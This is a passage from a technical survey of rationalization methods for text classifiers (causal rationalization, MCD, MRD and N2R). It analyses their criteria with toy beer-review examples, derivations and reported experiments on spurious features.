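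In the toy beer graph, the label is positive for 90 per cent of reviews that praise the aroma and 10 per cent of those that criticise it, so PNS lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The data do not settle the exact value because they fit two populations of reviews. In one, the label follows the text in 80 per cent of reviews, is positive regardless in 10 per cent and negative regardless in 10 per cent. In the other, the label follows the text in 90 per cent of reviews and contradicts it in 10 per cent. Monotonicity, the assumption that adding the cause never prevents the outcome, rules out reviews whose label contradicts the text and so fixes PNS at 0.8.

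The condition about common causes matters more. For praise of the palate, the same subtraction gives 0.756 − 0.244 = 0.512, but the true PNS is zero because changing the palate text never changes the aroma label.

### From the labeller's marks to a score

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) use these probabilities to judge the features that a model extracts from its input. They call a feature non-spurious if it is a sufficient cause of the label and efficient if it is a necessary one. In pictures of dogs, "dog face and four legs" is an inefficient feature, because deleting a leg removes the feature but leaves a picture of a dog. They also define a conditional version of PNS, which changes one feature and holds the others fixed.

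Zhang and colleagues adapted the conditional version to words. In their causal graph, a labeller reads a review, marks the important words and then decides on the label from the marked words alone. The text stays fixed, and the intervention changes the mask. For a selected token $j$ in a text $x$ with label $y$, the score is

$$\text{CPNS}_j = P\big(Y(m_j, m_{-j}) = y,\; Y(1-m_j, m_{-j}) \ne y \mid X = x\big)$$

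where $m_{-j}$ is the rest of the mask. This is the probability that the labeller would choose $y$ with token $j$ marked and something else with it unmarked. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Consistency: if the labeller did use a certain mask, the recorded label is the one that imposing this mask would have produced.
- Ignorability: once the text is known, nothing else affects both which words the labeller marks and how the label would respond to the marks.
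- Monotonicity: marking token $j$ never changes the correct label to a wrong one.

Monotonicity is doubtful for language. In "not good", a labeller who marked only "good" would choose the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, especially during training, and so they use a lower bound that doesn't need it. Let $p_1$ be the probability of $y$ with the token and $p_0$ the probability without it. Two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ must occur together with probability at least $a + b - 1$. Here $a = p_1$ and $b = 1 - p_0$, so the bound is $p_1 + (1 - p_0) - 1 = p_1 - p_0$. Since a probability can't be negative,

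$$\text{CPNS}_j \ge \max[0,\; p(y \mid \text{rationale}) - p(y \mid \text{rationale without token } j)]$$

The score for a whole rationale is the geometric mean of its tokens' scores. Zhang and colleagues wanted a product, as in a likelihood, but a plain product would shrink as the rationale got longer.

### One training step in CR

CR keeps the usual selector and predictor, both built on BERT. After the predictor has classified a review from its rationale, CR adds two steps before the program calculates the loss:

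1. The program picks a random subset of the selected tokens. The subset's size is 5 per cent of the review's length, or four or five tokens in a 90-token review.
2. For each token in the subset, the program drops that token, keeps the rest of the rationale and runs the predictor again.

If $s_j$ is the estimated score of token $j$ and $r$ is the random subset, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\,\delta(M) - \frac{\mu}{|r|}\sum_{j \in r} \log(s_j + c)$$

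The first term is cross-entropy, $\delta$ penalises long rationales, and the last term lowers the loss when individual words matter to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.1 and $c$ to 1.

CR drops one token at a time, which requires fewer comparisons but doesn't measure the words' joint effect. Comparing a nine-token rationale with all 511 other possible selections would measure that effect. CR needs at most nine comparisons, and the random subset reduces the number further.

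### What the added constant does

For example, given the rationale "the wonderful smell", the predictor assigns the correct label a probability of 0.90. The last two columns of the table show $1/(s_j + c)$, the factor that determines how strongly training pushes each positive score up.

| Word removed | Probability of the correct label | Score | Factor with c = 1 | Factor with c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
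| wonderful | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 3.2 |
| smell | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 16.7 |
| the | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |

The geometric mean of the scores is zero, because a single useless word makes the whole product zero. Its logarithm is minus infinity, which would break the training, so Zhang and colleagues add $c$ to each score. They write that the value of $c$ "has no influence on the optimization". That would be true of a constant added outside the logarithm, but inside it the constant changes the gradient. With $c = 1$, training pushes almost equally hard on every word. With $c = 0.01$, it pushes about 31 times as hard on a word with a score near zero as on "wonderful". (For a word whose removal raises the probability, the bound is flat at zero and gives no gradient at all.)

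The constant $c$ can also change which rationale scores higher. In an alternative three-word rationale, removing any one word lowers the probability by 0.10. With $c = 1$, the average logarithm is 0.104 for "the wonderful smell" and 0.095 for the alternative. With $c = 0.01$, the averages are −2.86 and −2.21, so the alternative scores higher.

For small scores, $\log(1 + s)$ is close to $s$. The published version of CR therefore maximises something close to the ordinary average of the scores, which a useless word lowers only slightly. The geometric mean in the definition would have penalised such a word much more.

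### Redundant words

Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 if its input includes either word or both, and 0.50 if it includes neither. When both words are in the rationale, removing one doesn't change the probability, so each scores zero. Removing both would lower the probability by 0.45. If the selector keeps only "great", that word scores 0.45. The causal term therefore favours dropping one of the words, although a person highlighting the review would probably mark both.

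Zhang and colleagues call this kind of dependence spillover. They argue that their combined score approximates the joint effect of the words if the spillover is uniform across words and sentences. Synonyms break that condition. Longer rationales usually contain more overlap, and in the beer data the average score fell as they increased the share of highlighted tokens from 1 to 20 per cent. They recommend comparing scores only between rationales of the same length.

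CR's insensitivity to redundant text also helps it detect some spurious text. In the toy graph, a perfect predictor assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a positive review that praises both aroma and palate. If the rationale includes both remarks, dropping the palate remark leaves this probability unchanged because the aroma text d-separates the palate text from the label, so the palate remark scores zero. Dropping the aroma remark lowers the probability to 0.756, so the aroma remark scores 0.144. But if the selector has chosen only the palate remark, that remark scores 0.756 − 0.5 = 0.256 and can't be identified as spurious from its score.

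The score also does not distinguish causes of the label from its effects. In Chang and colleagues' three-variable example, the smell remark causes the label and the label causes the overall verdict. The remark and the verdict each score 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when either is the whole rationale. If both are favourable and the selector keeps both, each scores about 0.09. The calculation uses only conditional probabilities, which are the same in both directions, so CR gives no more reason than MMI does to choose the smell remark over the verdict.

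Unlike CR, Wang and Jordan's own method, CAUSAL-REP, uses a statistical model to estimate the hidden common cause of the input features, then compares cases in which that cause has the same value. When a real cause and a spurious feature always occur together in the training data, the method captures neither. This is reasonable, since the data give no way to tell them apart, but it leaves the label unexplained.

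The test of CAUSAL-REP on text used reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp. The words "as", "also", "am" and "an" were added at random to positive training reviews, which gave them a correlation of about 0.9 with the label. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, ranked the added words among its most informative, while CAUSAL-REP found words more relevant to the ratings. On a different dataset, of Kindle reviews, avoiding shortcuts reduced accuracy on ordinary test reviews, where CAUSAL-REP was right 61.8 per cent of the time, against 85.0 for logistic regression. CAUSAL-REP did better on counterfactual reviews, with 57.2 per cent against 46.8.

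### A score for the label or for the predictor

Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns a labeller's decisions, but the training data contain only one label for each review. They do not show which words the labeller marked or what the labeller would have decided with a word unmarked. CR uses the predictor's output instead, so the resulting score measures how much this predictor's answer depends on the word. The score is informative about the label only to the extent that the predictor's probabilities are right for both the full rationale and the shortened one.

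Training widens the gap because the causal term adjusts the predictor as well as the selector. Suppose removing a word lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85. If the predictor learns to output 0.60 whenever the word is missing, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.30, although the relationship between the word and the label in the data hasn't changed.

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) explain trained hate-speech classifiers and make claims only about the model. They give each word separate scores for necessity and sufficiency. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for the hate-speech label, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not sufficient, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

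Balkır and colleagues also avoid deleting words, and instead mask groups of words and fill the gaps with a language model. Deletion can leave a fragment unlike anything a classifier has seen, so that the output changes because the text is odd and not because the word mattered. CR is less exposed to this problem, since its predictor learns from fragments. To estimate a word's necessity, Balkır and colleagues replace groups that include it and see how often the prediction changes. To estimate its sufficiency, they replace groups of other words and see how often the prediction stays the same. They trained the language model only on neutral text. Otherwise it might respond to the word "women" by filling a gap with something hateful, and the method would wrongly attribute the classifier's prediction to "women".

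The separate scores revealed different faults. In one classifier, "Muslims" had an average sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" only 0.29. It flagged 78 per cent of neutral or positive statements about Muslims as hateful, and 2 per cent of those about women. Another classifier, trained to detect abuse in general, gave both words its lowest necessity scores and flagged 37 per cent of complaints about objects such as cauliflower. SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a single importance score, rated "Muslims" almost the same (0.39 and 0.37) in two classifiers that wrongly flagged 78 and 22 per cent of harmless mentions. CR also combines necessity and sufficiency in one number, so a low score doesn't show which of the two is missing.

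### The three-feature simulation

Zhang and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data with three numerical features. The label depended only on $X_1$ and $X_2$, which were correlated, and $X_3$ was $X_1$ plus random noise. They trained a logistic regression on each combination of features, and calculated a feature's score by training another regression without it. Each training and test set contained 2,000 examples, and they ran the simulation ten times.

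On test data like the training data, the true pair of features and the full set of three were equally accurate, but the true pair had the highest score. When Zhang and colleagues changed the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the true pair had the highest accuracy and the highest score.

The result confirms that the score can identify a feature that adds nothing once the real causes are known. This is the favourable case, like the palate remark beside the aroma remark. The simulation doesn't include a feature caused by the label, which is where the score should fail. It also retrains the model after each removal, so the probabilities describe the label fairly well. CR uses one predictor for every shortened rationale, while the causal term is also changing that predictor.

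### Planted punctuation in beer reviews

For a test on real text, Zhang and colleagues adapted Yu and colleagues' experiment with a planted comma or full stop. The mark again agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time, but only the training and validation reviews contained it. The comparison included variational information bottleneck (VIB), a cooperative method with the same sparsity penalty as CR but no causal term. The table shows how often each method selected the planted mark in validation reviews, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

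| Method | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| VIB | 97.6 | 23.2 |
| A2R | 60.7 | 39.7 |
| FR | 41.2 | 11.6 |
| INVRAT | 40.3 | 7.2 |
| CR | 37.9 | 3.0 |

The comparison with VIB is the best evidence for the causal term, which reduced how often the mark was selected by 59.7 points for aroma and 20.2 for palate. The comparison with FR gives weaker support, because FR has no causal term but selected the mark only 3.3 points more often than CR for aroma. CR and INVRAT differed by 2.4 points for aroma, which is less than INVRAT's standard deviation of 3.1.

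INVRAT also had little opportunity to benefit from its use of environments. The public beer data include a rating for only one aspect of each review, so Zhang and colleagues had to predict the missing ratings from the text before they could construct environments. The planted mark was equally reliable throughout the data, so environments built from ratings gave INVRAT little information about it, unlike the two environments in Chang and colleagues' film-review test.

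It isn't obvious why CR avoids the mark. The experimenters chose each mark according to the label, so in a causal graph the mark is an effect of the label. If a perfect predictor sees only a mark that agrees with the label, the mark scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Beside an aroma remark that indicates the correct label 90 per cent of the time, the mark still scores 0.07, so the theory favours keeping it. One possible explanation is that the causal term favours predictors that depend on every selected word, which discourages reliance on a single comma, but no experiment tests this.

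On test reviews without planted marks, CR had the highest accuracy for aroma, at 85.0 per cent compared with 84.5 for FR. For palate, CR's accuracy was 73.0 per cent, below FR's 76.2 and INVRAT's 76.5. With other training settings, FR also matched the human highlights more closely than CR did in this test, though usually with some loss of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the CPNS bound for the competing methods on ordinary beer reviews. CR had the highest values, as expected, because it is trained to increase them. FR had the lowest, even though it was fairly good at avoiding planted marks, so a low score did not go with a strong reliance on shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FR scored low because it selects cautiously and misses some necessary words.

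### Medical claims and long texts

Zhang and colleagues also applied CR to insurance claims, to identify patients with geographic atrophy, a disease of the retina. The data covered 10,000 patients with the diagnosis and 30,000 without it. Each record was a sequence of 100 to 150 codes for diagnoses and treatments, and the selector kept 5 per cent of them. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it. CR reached 84.3 per cent, compared with 84.2 for FR, 84.0 for VIB and 83.3 for RNP. The standard deviations were up to 1.0 point, so these results are practically equal.

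No experts highlighted the important codes, so the evidence about explanations comes from examples. For one patient, CR and VIB both selected codes for visual field defects, an irregular heartbeat and diabetes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strong risk factors. The causal graph also fits this task poorly, because marking codes in an insurance record doesn't produce a diagnosis. An eye disease can lead to codes for poor vision, and CR can't distinguish such effects from causes.

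CR requires a lot of computation on long texts because of the extra predictor runs. Zhang and colleagues kept only beer reviews of up to 120 tokens and list long texts as the method's main limitation. But they also got good results on hotel reviews averaging 709 tokens, and concluded that CR can be considered for long texts. Scoring 5 per cent of the tokens in a review of that length takes about 35 extra runs each time the review appears in a training step. Scoring whole clauses or sentences, which they propose as future work, would reduce the number of runs. It would also help with synonyms in the same sentence, but not with repeated praise of the aroma in separate sentences.

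### Rationales that language models write

Recent work applies the same ideas to explanations that a language model writes itself, where the unit is a step of reasoning and not a word of the input. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines PN, PS and PNS for such steps by replacing a step with an alternative one. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, remove steps instead. Their models judge whether a claim from social media is real or fake and write out a series of checks. The contribution of step $l$ is

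$$\Delta_l = \log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{claim, all steps}) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{claim, all steps except } l)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's verdict. This is CR's comparison on a logarithmic scale, without the cut-off at zero, and it measures support for the verdict whether or not the verdict is right.

In rationales that led to correct verdicts, 42.85 per cent of the steps had a negative contribution, meaning that removing them made the model more confident. Wang and colleagues conclude that many correct answers come with unnecessary reasoning. But the share was almost as high for incorrect verdicts (41.55 per cent), so it is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning led to the right answer.

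They also report that only 2.8 per cent of rationales were sufficient with their two most important steps, and 12.9 per cent with four. The test requires the logarithm of the probability from the chosen steps to be at least 0.99 times the logarithm from the full rationale. This is stricter than it looks, because logarithms of probabilities are negative and multiplying by 0.99 raises the threshold. If the full rationale gives the verdict a probability of 0.900, the chosen steps alone must give it about 0.901, so a rationale whose best two steps did nearly as well as the whole would fail.

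Wang and colleagues' practical aim was to choose training data. Three large models wrote 948,000 rationales for 316,000 claims, and the researchers kept about 200,000 based on whether the verdict was correct, how much each step contributed, and how often useful kinds of check recurred across models. A small language model trained on this selection was 4.1 to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on four benchmarks than the same model trained on all 598,000 rationales with correct verdicts. It was also at least 2.4 points more accurate than when trained on a similar number of correct rationales from any single large model.

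The evidence that the explanations themselves improved is weaker. An automated judge rated the small model's rationales slightly less misleading than those of one of the models that supplied its training data (2.13 versus 2.30 on a 1-to-5 scale). The judge had also supplied some of that training data, and the ratings did not include a model trained on unfiltered rationales.

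## Judging a rationale by the text left out

Causal rationalization tests a rationale by deleting its words one at a time. Liu and colleagues proposed two criteria that also use the text the selector leaves out. Minimum conditional dependence (MCD), introduced in 2023, requires that the unselected text add no information about the label beyond what the rationale provides. Maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), introduced in 2024, rewards the selector for removing text whose loss changes the prediction. Both methods need only texts and labels, not environments, extra ratings or human highlights, and both papers present their criterion as a replacement for MMI.

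### The theorem behind MCD

In the toy beer graph, the palate text adds no information about the aroma label once a reader knows the aroma text. MCD generalises this fact. Let $Z$ be the rationale, $X_{-Z}$ the unselected text and $X_R$ the set of all direct causes of the label in the text. Liu and colleagues prove that if the label has no causal effect on anything in the text, then

$$Z \text{ d-separates } X_{-Z} \text{ from } Y \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad X_R \subseteq Z$$

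The proof follows the paths in the graph. If the selector leaves out a direct cause, no known variable can block the arrow from that cause to the label. If the rationale contains all the direct causes, it blocks every path that ends with an arrow into the label, because each of these paths passes through a direct cause just before the label. Any other path to the label would have to use an arrow that leaves it, and the assumption rules out such arrows.

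Liu and colleagues consider the assumption natural for most datasets, because annotators label texts that already exist and don't edit them afterwards. They give two exceptions. In one set of coloured digits, people labelled each image and then edited it to suit the label. In some time series, annotators change how they collect later data in response to earlier labels. Half of the theorem still holds in such cases. A rationale that d-separates the rest of the text from the label still includes every direct cause of the label, but it may also have to include effects of the label.

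The proof also assumes that every direct cause of the label appears in the text, a condition the paper doesn't list. The BeerAdvocate ratings violate this condition because the drinkers scored the beers, not their reviews.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much text the rationale can include. The full text meets its condition, and so does the aroma remark plus any amount of irrelevant text. MCD uses the length penalty to remove the excess.

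### One training step in MCD

The selector and the predictor have the same structure as in RNP. A training step runs as follows:

1. The selector chooses a rationale.
2. The predictor classifies the review twice, once from the rationale and once from the full text. The errors in both predictions adjust the predictor but not the selector.
3. The program freezes the predictor and adjusts the selector to bring the two predictions closer together.

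The selector's loss in the last step is

$$D_{KL}\big(\hat{P}(Y \mid X)\,\|\,\hat{P}(Y \mid Z)\big) + \Omega(M)$$

where $\Omega(M)$ is the usual penalty on length and continuity. If the divergence is zero for every review, the predictor learns nothing from the unselected text that it couldn't learn from the rationale. In the review from the smoky bar in Portland, MCD selected only the aroma remark. RNP had selected only the palate remark, while FR and Inter-RAT had selected some of both.

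Liu and colleagues note that other measures of dependence would also work. They tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of $D_{KL}$, and found that each of the two divergences produced better rationales than the other in some tests.

### Removing text instead of keeping it

MRD reverses the comparison. If someone deletes the palate text from a review, or the name of the city, the aroma text is still there and the probability of the label stays the same. Deleting the aroma text changes it. If $S$ is spurious text, $N$ is noise and $C$ is the causal text, then

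$$P(Y \mid X_{-S}) = P(Y \mid X_{-N}) = P(Y \mid X) \ne P(Y \mid X_{-C})$$

MRD therefore trains the predictor on full reviews and on reviews with the rationale removed, and adjusts the selector to make the two predictions as different as possible:

$$\max_{M}\; D_{KL}\big(\hat{P}(Y \mid X)\,\|\,\hat{P}(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big) - \Omega(M)$$

(One formula in the paper has the two distributions the other way round, but the training objective and the published code use this order.)

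Liu and colleagues claim that MRD has an advantage in the search for the rationale. Under MMI, a selector that starts by choosing noise can improve by moving to either the aroma text or the palate text, and it may get stuck on the palate text. A penalty on spurious text solves this only if the penalty is the right size. In the toy graph, the uncertainty about the label is 0.693 nats after reading noise, 0.556 after reading the palate text and 0.325 after reading the aroma text. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) A penalty of 0.05 on the palate text still leaves it better than noise. A penalty of 0.5 makes it worse than noise, so a selector that starts on the palate text can improve by moving to noise such as the name of the city. Only a penalty of about 0.138 makes the two equal, and another kind of spurious text might need a different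 penalty.

MRD treats spurious text and plain noise alike without any tuning, because removing either one doesn't raise the score. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that causal text is normally at least as informative about the label as spurious text, so a perfect search under MMI would usually find it too. They don't claim that MMI has the wrong target, only that spurious text obstructs the search.

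MRD has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Its predictor never trains on the rationale alone, so it doesn't base its predictions on the rationale alone. RNP guarantees that dropped words cannot affect the prediction, but this holds for MRD only if someone trains another predictor on the selected words. The paper reports how well those words match the human highlights, but not how accurately texts can be classified from them.

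### The three criteria on the toy beer graph

The table compares the three criteria for several possible rationales, with values in nats calculated from exact probabilities. Higher values are better for MMI and MRD, while lower values are better for MCD.

| Selected text | Mutual information with the label (MMI) | MCD loss | MRD reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the city | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Palate | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0 |
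| Aroma | 0.368 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Aroma and name of the city | 0.368 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Aroma and palate | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |

The 0.231 figure is an average over reviews. When a review praises both aroma and palate, the label is positive with probability 0.9 given the full text and 0.756 given the palate text alone, and the divergence between these predictions is 0.068. When the review praises the palate but criticises the aroma, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.756, and the divergence is 0.972. The two remarks agree in 82 per cent of reviews, so the average is 0.82 × 0.068 + 0.18 × 0.972, or about 0.231.

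All three criteria select the aroma text if the rationale has room for one remark. With room for two, MMI and MCD give the same score whatever fills the remaining space, but MRD gives the highest score when the palate text fills it. Once the aroma text is removed, the palate text is the best remaining clue to the label, and removing it too raises the reward from 0.231 to 0.368. MRD therefore treats spurious text as noise only while the causal text is still unselected.

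People highlighted 12 to 19 per cent of the text in the beer reviews, so a selector that keeps 30 per cent must also keep text they didn't highlight. On beer palate, MRD's lead over MCD shrank from 10.4 points of rationale F1 at 10 per cent sparsity to 0.1 at 30 per cent, which fits the theory. But its lead grew on all three hotel datasets, so the theory is at best a rough guide to what real selectors do.

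Repetition causes the opposite problem, much as redundant words do for CR. If a drinker praises the aroma in two sentences, MRD treats each sentence on its own as noise and rewards the selector only for removing both. Under MCD, either sentence brings the loss close to zero, so adding the other can lower it only slightly further.

### What the two criteria optimise

Neither paper gives the following derivation, but it needs only the definitions. With exact probabilities, the average MCD loss is

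$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z))\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y \mid Z)}\right] = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z)$$

The first step works because the selector chooses the rationale from the text alone, so the rationale contains no information about the label that the text lacks. The dataset fixes $I(Y;X)$, the full text's information about the label, so minimising the MCD loss is the same as maximising $I(Y;Z)$, which is MMI. Accordingly, the MMI and MCD columns in the table add up to 0.368 in every row, apart from rounding.

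With exact probabilities, MCD therefore has the same optimum as MMI, the criterion it was meant to replace. The theorem still holds, but it applies equally to MMI, because under the same assumptions any rationale as informative as the full text must contain all the direct causes. If the length limit is too short to fit them all, both criteria select the most informative text, whether or not it is causal.

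The same steps, with $X_{-Z}$ in place of $Z$, show that the MRD reward equals $I(Y;X) - I(Y;X_{-Z})$. MRD therefore minimises the information about the label in the unselected text. Complement control has the same aim, and penalises the selector for leaving useful evidence unselected.

In an appendix to the MRD paper, Liu and colleagues write that earlier methods used the unselected text to make rationales comprehensive, not causal, and had to balance this aim against others, whereas MRD relies on the unselected text alone. The methods do differ, since complement control keeps the accuracy term in the selector's loss and MRD drops it. But a different purpose doesn't change the quantity that training optimises, and MRD still has the conflict between comprehensiveness and causality, as the last row of the table shows.

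By the chain rule for information, the MRD reward also equals $I(Y;Z \mid X_{-Z})$, the information that only the rationale supplies. This gives MRD a theoretical advantage over MMI. If the theorem's assumptions hold, spurious text alone gets no reward, however informative it is, because the causes are still in the remaining text and supply the same information. MMI and MCD can rank a very informative piece of spurious text above part of a long causal passage.

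MRD is also better protected against degeneration. The theorem treats the rationale as a fixed part of the text, such as "the aroma remark", but a selector can choose different parts of different reviews. It could keep the name of the city when the review praises the aroma and the size of the bottle when it doesn't. Given this rationale, the label would be positive with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the same as given the full text, so the MCD loss would be zero even though the rationale contains no cause. *Hide&Seek* (2026) constructs an even simpler signal, in which the selector omits a feature when its value is in a certain range and the predictor treats the gap as evidence of that value. MRD gives no reward for the city-or-bottle code, because the aroma text remains among the unselected words.

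Liu and colleagues argue that MCD handles such codes too, because the choice of words adds no information once the aroma text is in the rationale. They are right, but the selector can also reach zero loss by using the code and leaving out the aroma text.

### What changes in training

If MCD and MMI have the same optimum, any advantage of MCD over ordinary cooperative training must come from how the networks learn and how well they approximate the true probabilities. This advantage can be large, because RNP often falls far short of its optimum.

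With the predictor frozen, the part of the MCD loss that depends on the selector's choice is

$$-\sum_y \hat{P}(y \mid X)\,\log \hat{P}(y \mid Z)$$

RNP's selector minimises the same expression with the recorded label in place of $\hat{P}(y \mid X)$. MCD's selector instead learns from the predictor's output on the full text, and MCD's predictor, unlike RNP's, trains on full texts as well as rationales.

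The predictor's judgement is a less noisy guide than the recorded label. In the toy graph, 10 per cent of labels contradict the aroma text. Suppose a selector is comparing the aroma text with noise, and the predictor is perfect. Under RNP, the aroma text reduces the loss by 0.588 in reviews where the label agrees with it and increases the loss by 1.609 in the others, for an average reduction of 0.368. Under MCD, the reduction is 0.368 in every review. The average is the same, but MCD's selector is never pushed to drop the aroma text by a label that contradicts it. Learning from a model's predicted probabilities instead of recorded labels is a form of distillation, which *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) applies to models of this kind.

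Training on full texts addresses a different problem, interlocking. MCD's predictor is trained on full reviews, so its input includes the aroma text even when the selector keeps only palate text. FR and A2R address interlocking in similar ways.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. In one setting, they report that MCD reached a rationale F1 similar to FR's in much less training time, which they attribute to avoiding local optima. Training an ordinary RNP whose predictor also reads full texts, while the selector still learns from the recorded labels, could separate the effect of the criterion from that of the repair, but neither paper reports this experiment.

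A full-text predictor can also lead the selector to choose the wrong text. If the predictor has learned to rely on the palate text, its predictions will vary with that text, and the selector can match them only by including it.

MRD also changes what the predictor learns from. At 10 per cent sparsity, RNP's predictor has to learn from a tenth of each review, and that tenth is mostly irrelevant at the start of training. MRD's predictor gets the other nine-tenths, which looks much like an ordinary review, so it should give sensible predictions early on. This may help explain MRD's results. Sharing one predictor between full and shortened reviews doesn't seem essential, because Liu and colleagues sometimes got better results with two.

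The effect of the predictor's mistakes also changes direction. If the predictor is exact on full texts but imperfect elsewhere, then

$$\text{MCD loss} = I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z) + \text{misfit on } Z$$

$$\text{MRD reward} = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X_{-Z}) + \text{misfit on } X_{-Z}$$

where the misfit is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's. MCD's selector, like RNP's, avoids text that the predictor reads badly. MRD's selector is rewarded for leaving such text behind. For example, if it removes "not" from "not good", the predictor may switch from a confident negative to a confident positive. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76, compared with 0.368 if the remaining text had simply been uninformative. In principle the predictor learns to expect such tricks, since it keeps training on the shortened reviews, but the selector may stay a step ahead.

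Researchers are still changing both the criterion and the game between the two networks. For example, *Learnable Game-Theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-Centric Self-Explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies policy optimisation to the game.

### Two clues that no criterion can tell apart

Better training cannot help when the data themselves don't distinguish a cause from an effect. In the three-variable example from Chang and colleagues, the smell remark $X_1$ is a cause of the smell label and the overall verdict $X_2$ is an effect of it. The probability of any combination of smell remark, label and verdict is

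$$P(x_1, y, x_2) = 0.5 \times P(y \mid x_1) \times P(x_2 \mid y)$$

where each conditional probability is 0.9 if the two values match and 0.1 if they don't. A good smell remark, a positive label and a bad verdict therefore occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. So do a bad smell remark, a positive label and a good verdict. Exchanging $X_1$ and $X_2$ never changes the result, and the palate remark depends on both in the same way.

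The smell remark and the verdict are interchangeable in the joint distribution. The data would be exactly the same if the verdict determined the label and the label then shaped the smell remark. Any criterion calculated from these data alone, including MMI, MCD, MRD and the necessity and sufficiency score, must therefore give the two the same score. A real selector may still select one over the other, perhaps because it is shorter or easier to learn, but that choice is not evidence about causes. Telling them apart requires information from outside these data, such as a second environment or knowledge of how people write reviews.

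The MCD loss is 0.146 nats for each of the three remarks, so MCD is no better than MMI at singling out the smell remark. The MRD reward is 0.091 for both the smell remark and the verdict but zero for the palate remark, so MRD rules out the palate remark. If the rationale can include two remarks, MCD selects the smell remark and the verdict, which together bring its loss to zero. MRD gives every pair the same reward, so it can no longer exclude the palate remark.

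The verdict causes a problem because the label influences it, which MCD's theorem assumes does not happen. Planted punctuation is also an effect of the label, so it breaks the same assumption. Suppose the mark agrees with the aroma label 80 per cent of the time, whatever the drinker wrote. The aroma text alone then has an MCD loss of 0.073 instead of zero, and the selector can remove that loss only by adding the mark, which takes one token. If the mark agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time, MCD would choose it over the aroma text. Under MRD, the 80 per cent mark earns a reward of 0.073 by itself, so it no longer looks like noise.

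Neither paper tests its method on text with planted punctuation. If a method left the planted mark out of its rationale, that would be welcome but hard to credit to the theory, which predicts that an ideal selector allowed to select enough text would keep the mark.

### Using the size of the predictor's representation

A third criterion from the same group, proposed by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Breaking Free from MMI*, does not compare predictions. It is motivated by the diminishing returns of MMI. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half shows that the writer is pleased, so a selector that has found one half gains little by adding the other. If two remarks each match the label 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the first provides 0.368 nats of information about the label and the second adds only 0.146.

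The predictor's output makes the problem worse. A typical predictor calculates a score and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, which flattens out at high scores. Raising the score from 0 to 2 reduces the cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.127, but raising it from 2 to 4 reduces it only to 0.018. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that information doesn't always diminish in this way. The words "not" and "good" are much more informative about the label together than separately.

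Researchers tested whether the problem occurs in practice by replacing some of the tokens in human highlights from beer reviews with random tokens from the same review, then feeding the result to a trained RNP predictor. Once more than about 60 per cent of the tokens were original highlighted ones, adding more of them improved accuracy and cross-entropy more slowly.

Another quantity, the norm of the encoder's output, kept rising, and rose faster as the share of genuine tokens grew. Before a predictor calculates its score, its encoder turns the text into a vector, and the norm is the length of this vector, $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots}$. Networks tend to respond strongly to the kinds of input they have learned to use and weakly to others. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two input numbers and ignores the second turns (1, 0) into a vector of length 2 and (0, 1) into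 one of length 0. Researchers had already used this property to detect inputs unlike a network's training data.

The resulting method, N2R (short for "norm to rationale"), leaves RNP's networks unchanged. The predictor still learns to classify from the rationale by minimising cross-entropy, but the selector minimises

$$-\log \|\text{Enc}(Z)\|_2 + \Omega(M)$$

where $\text{Enc}(Z)$ is the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the rationale. The rationales matched the human highlights better than RNP's on all four text datasets, and better still when the selector's loss included both the norm and the cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues explain that the two complement each other: cross-entropy gives the selector clear guidance early in training, when it has found few of the right words, and the norm takes over later.

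A large norm shows that the predictor can use a piece of text, not that the text caused the label, so the criterion does not favour causes over spurious text. In N2R, the label influences the selector only through what the predictor has learned. If early rationales are about the palate, the predictor learns to use palate text, palate text gets a large norm, and the criterion rewards the selector for continuing to choose it.

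The main experiments don't test this weakness, because the beer training sets are the same sizes as the decorrelated ones. The experiments also don't include MCD or MRD. The paper's only evidence about a spurious feature comes from bird photographs, which the networks had to classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In one example, RNP selected a small part of the bird and a large area of water, while N2R selected the whole bird.

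## Correlations that the selector itself creates

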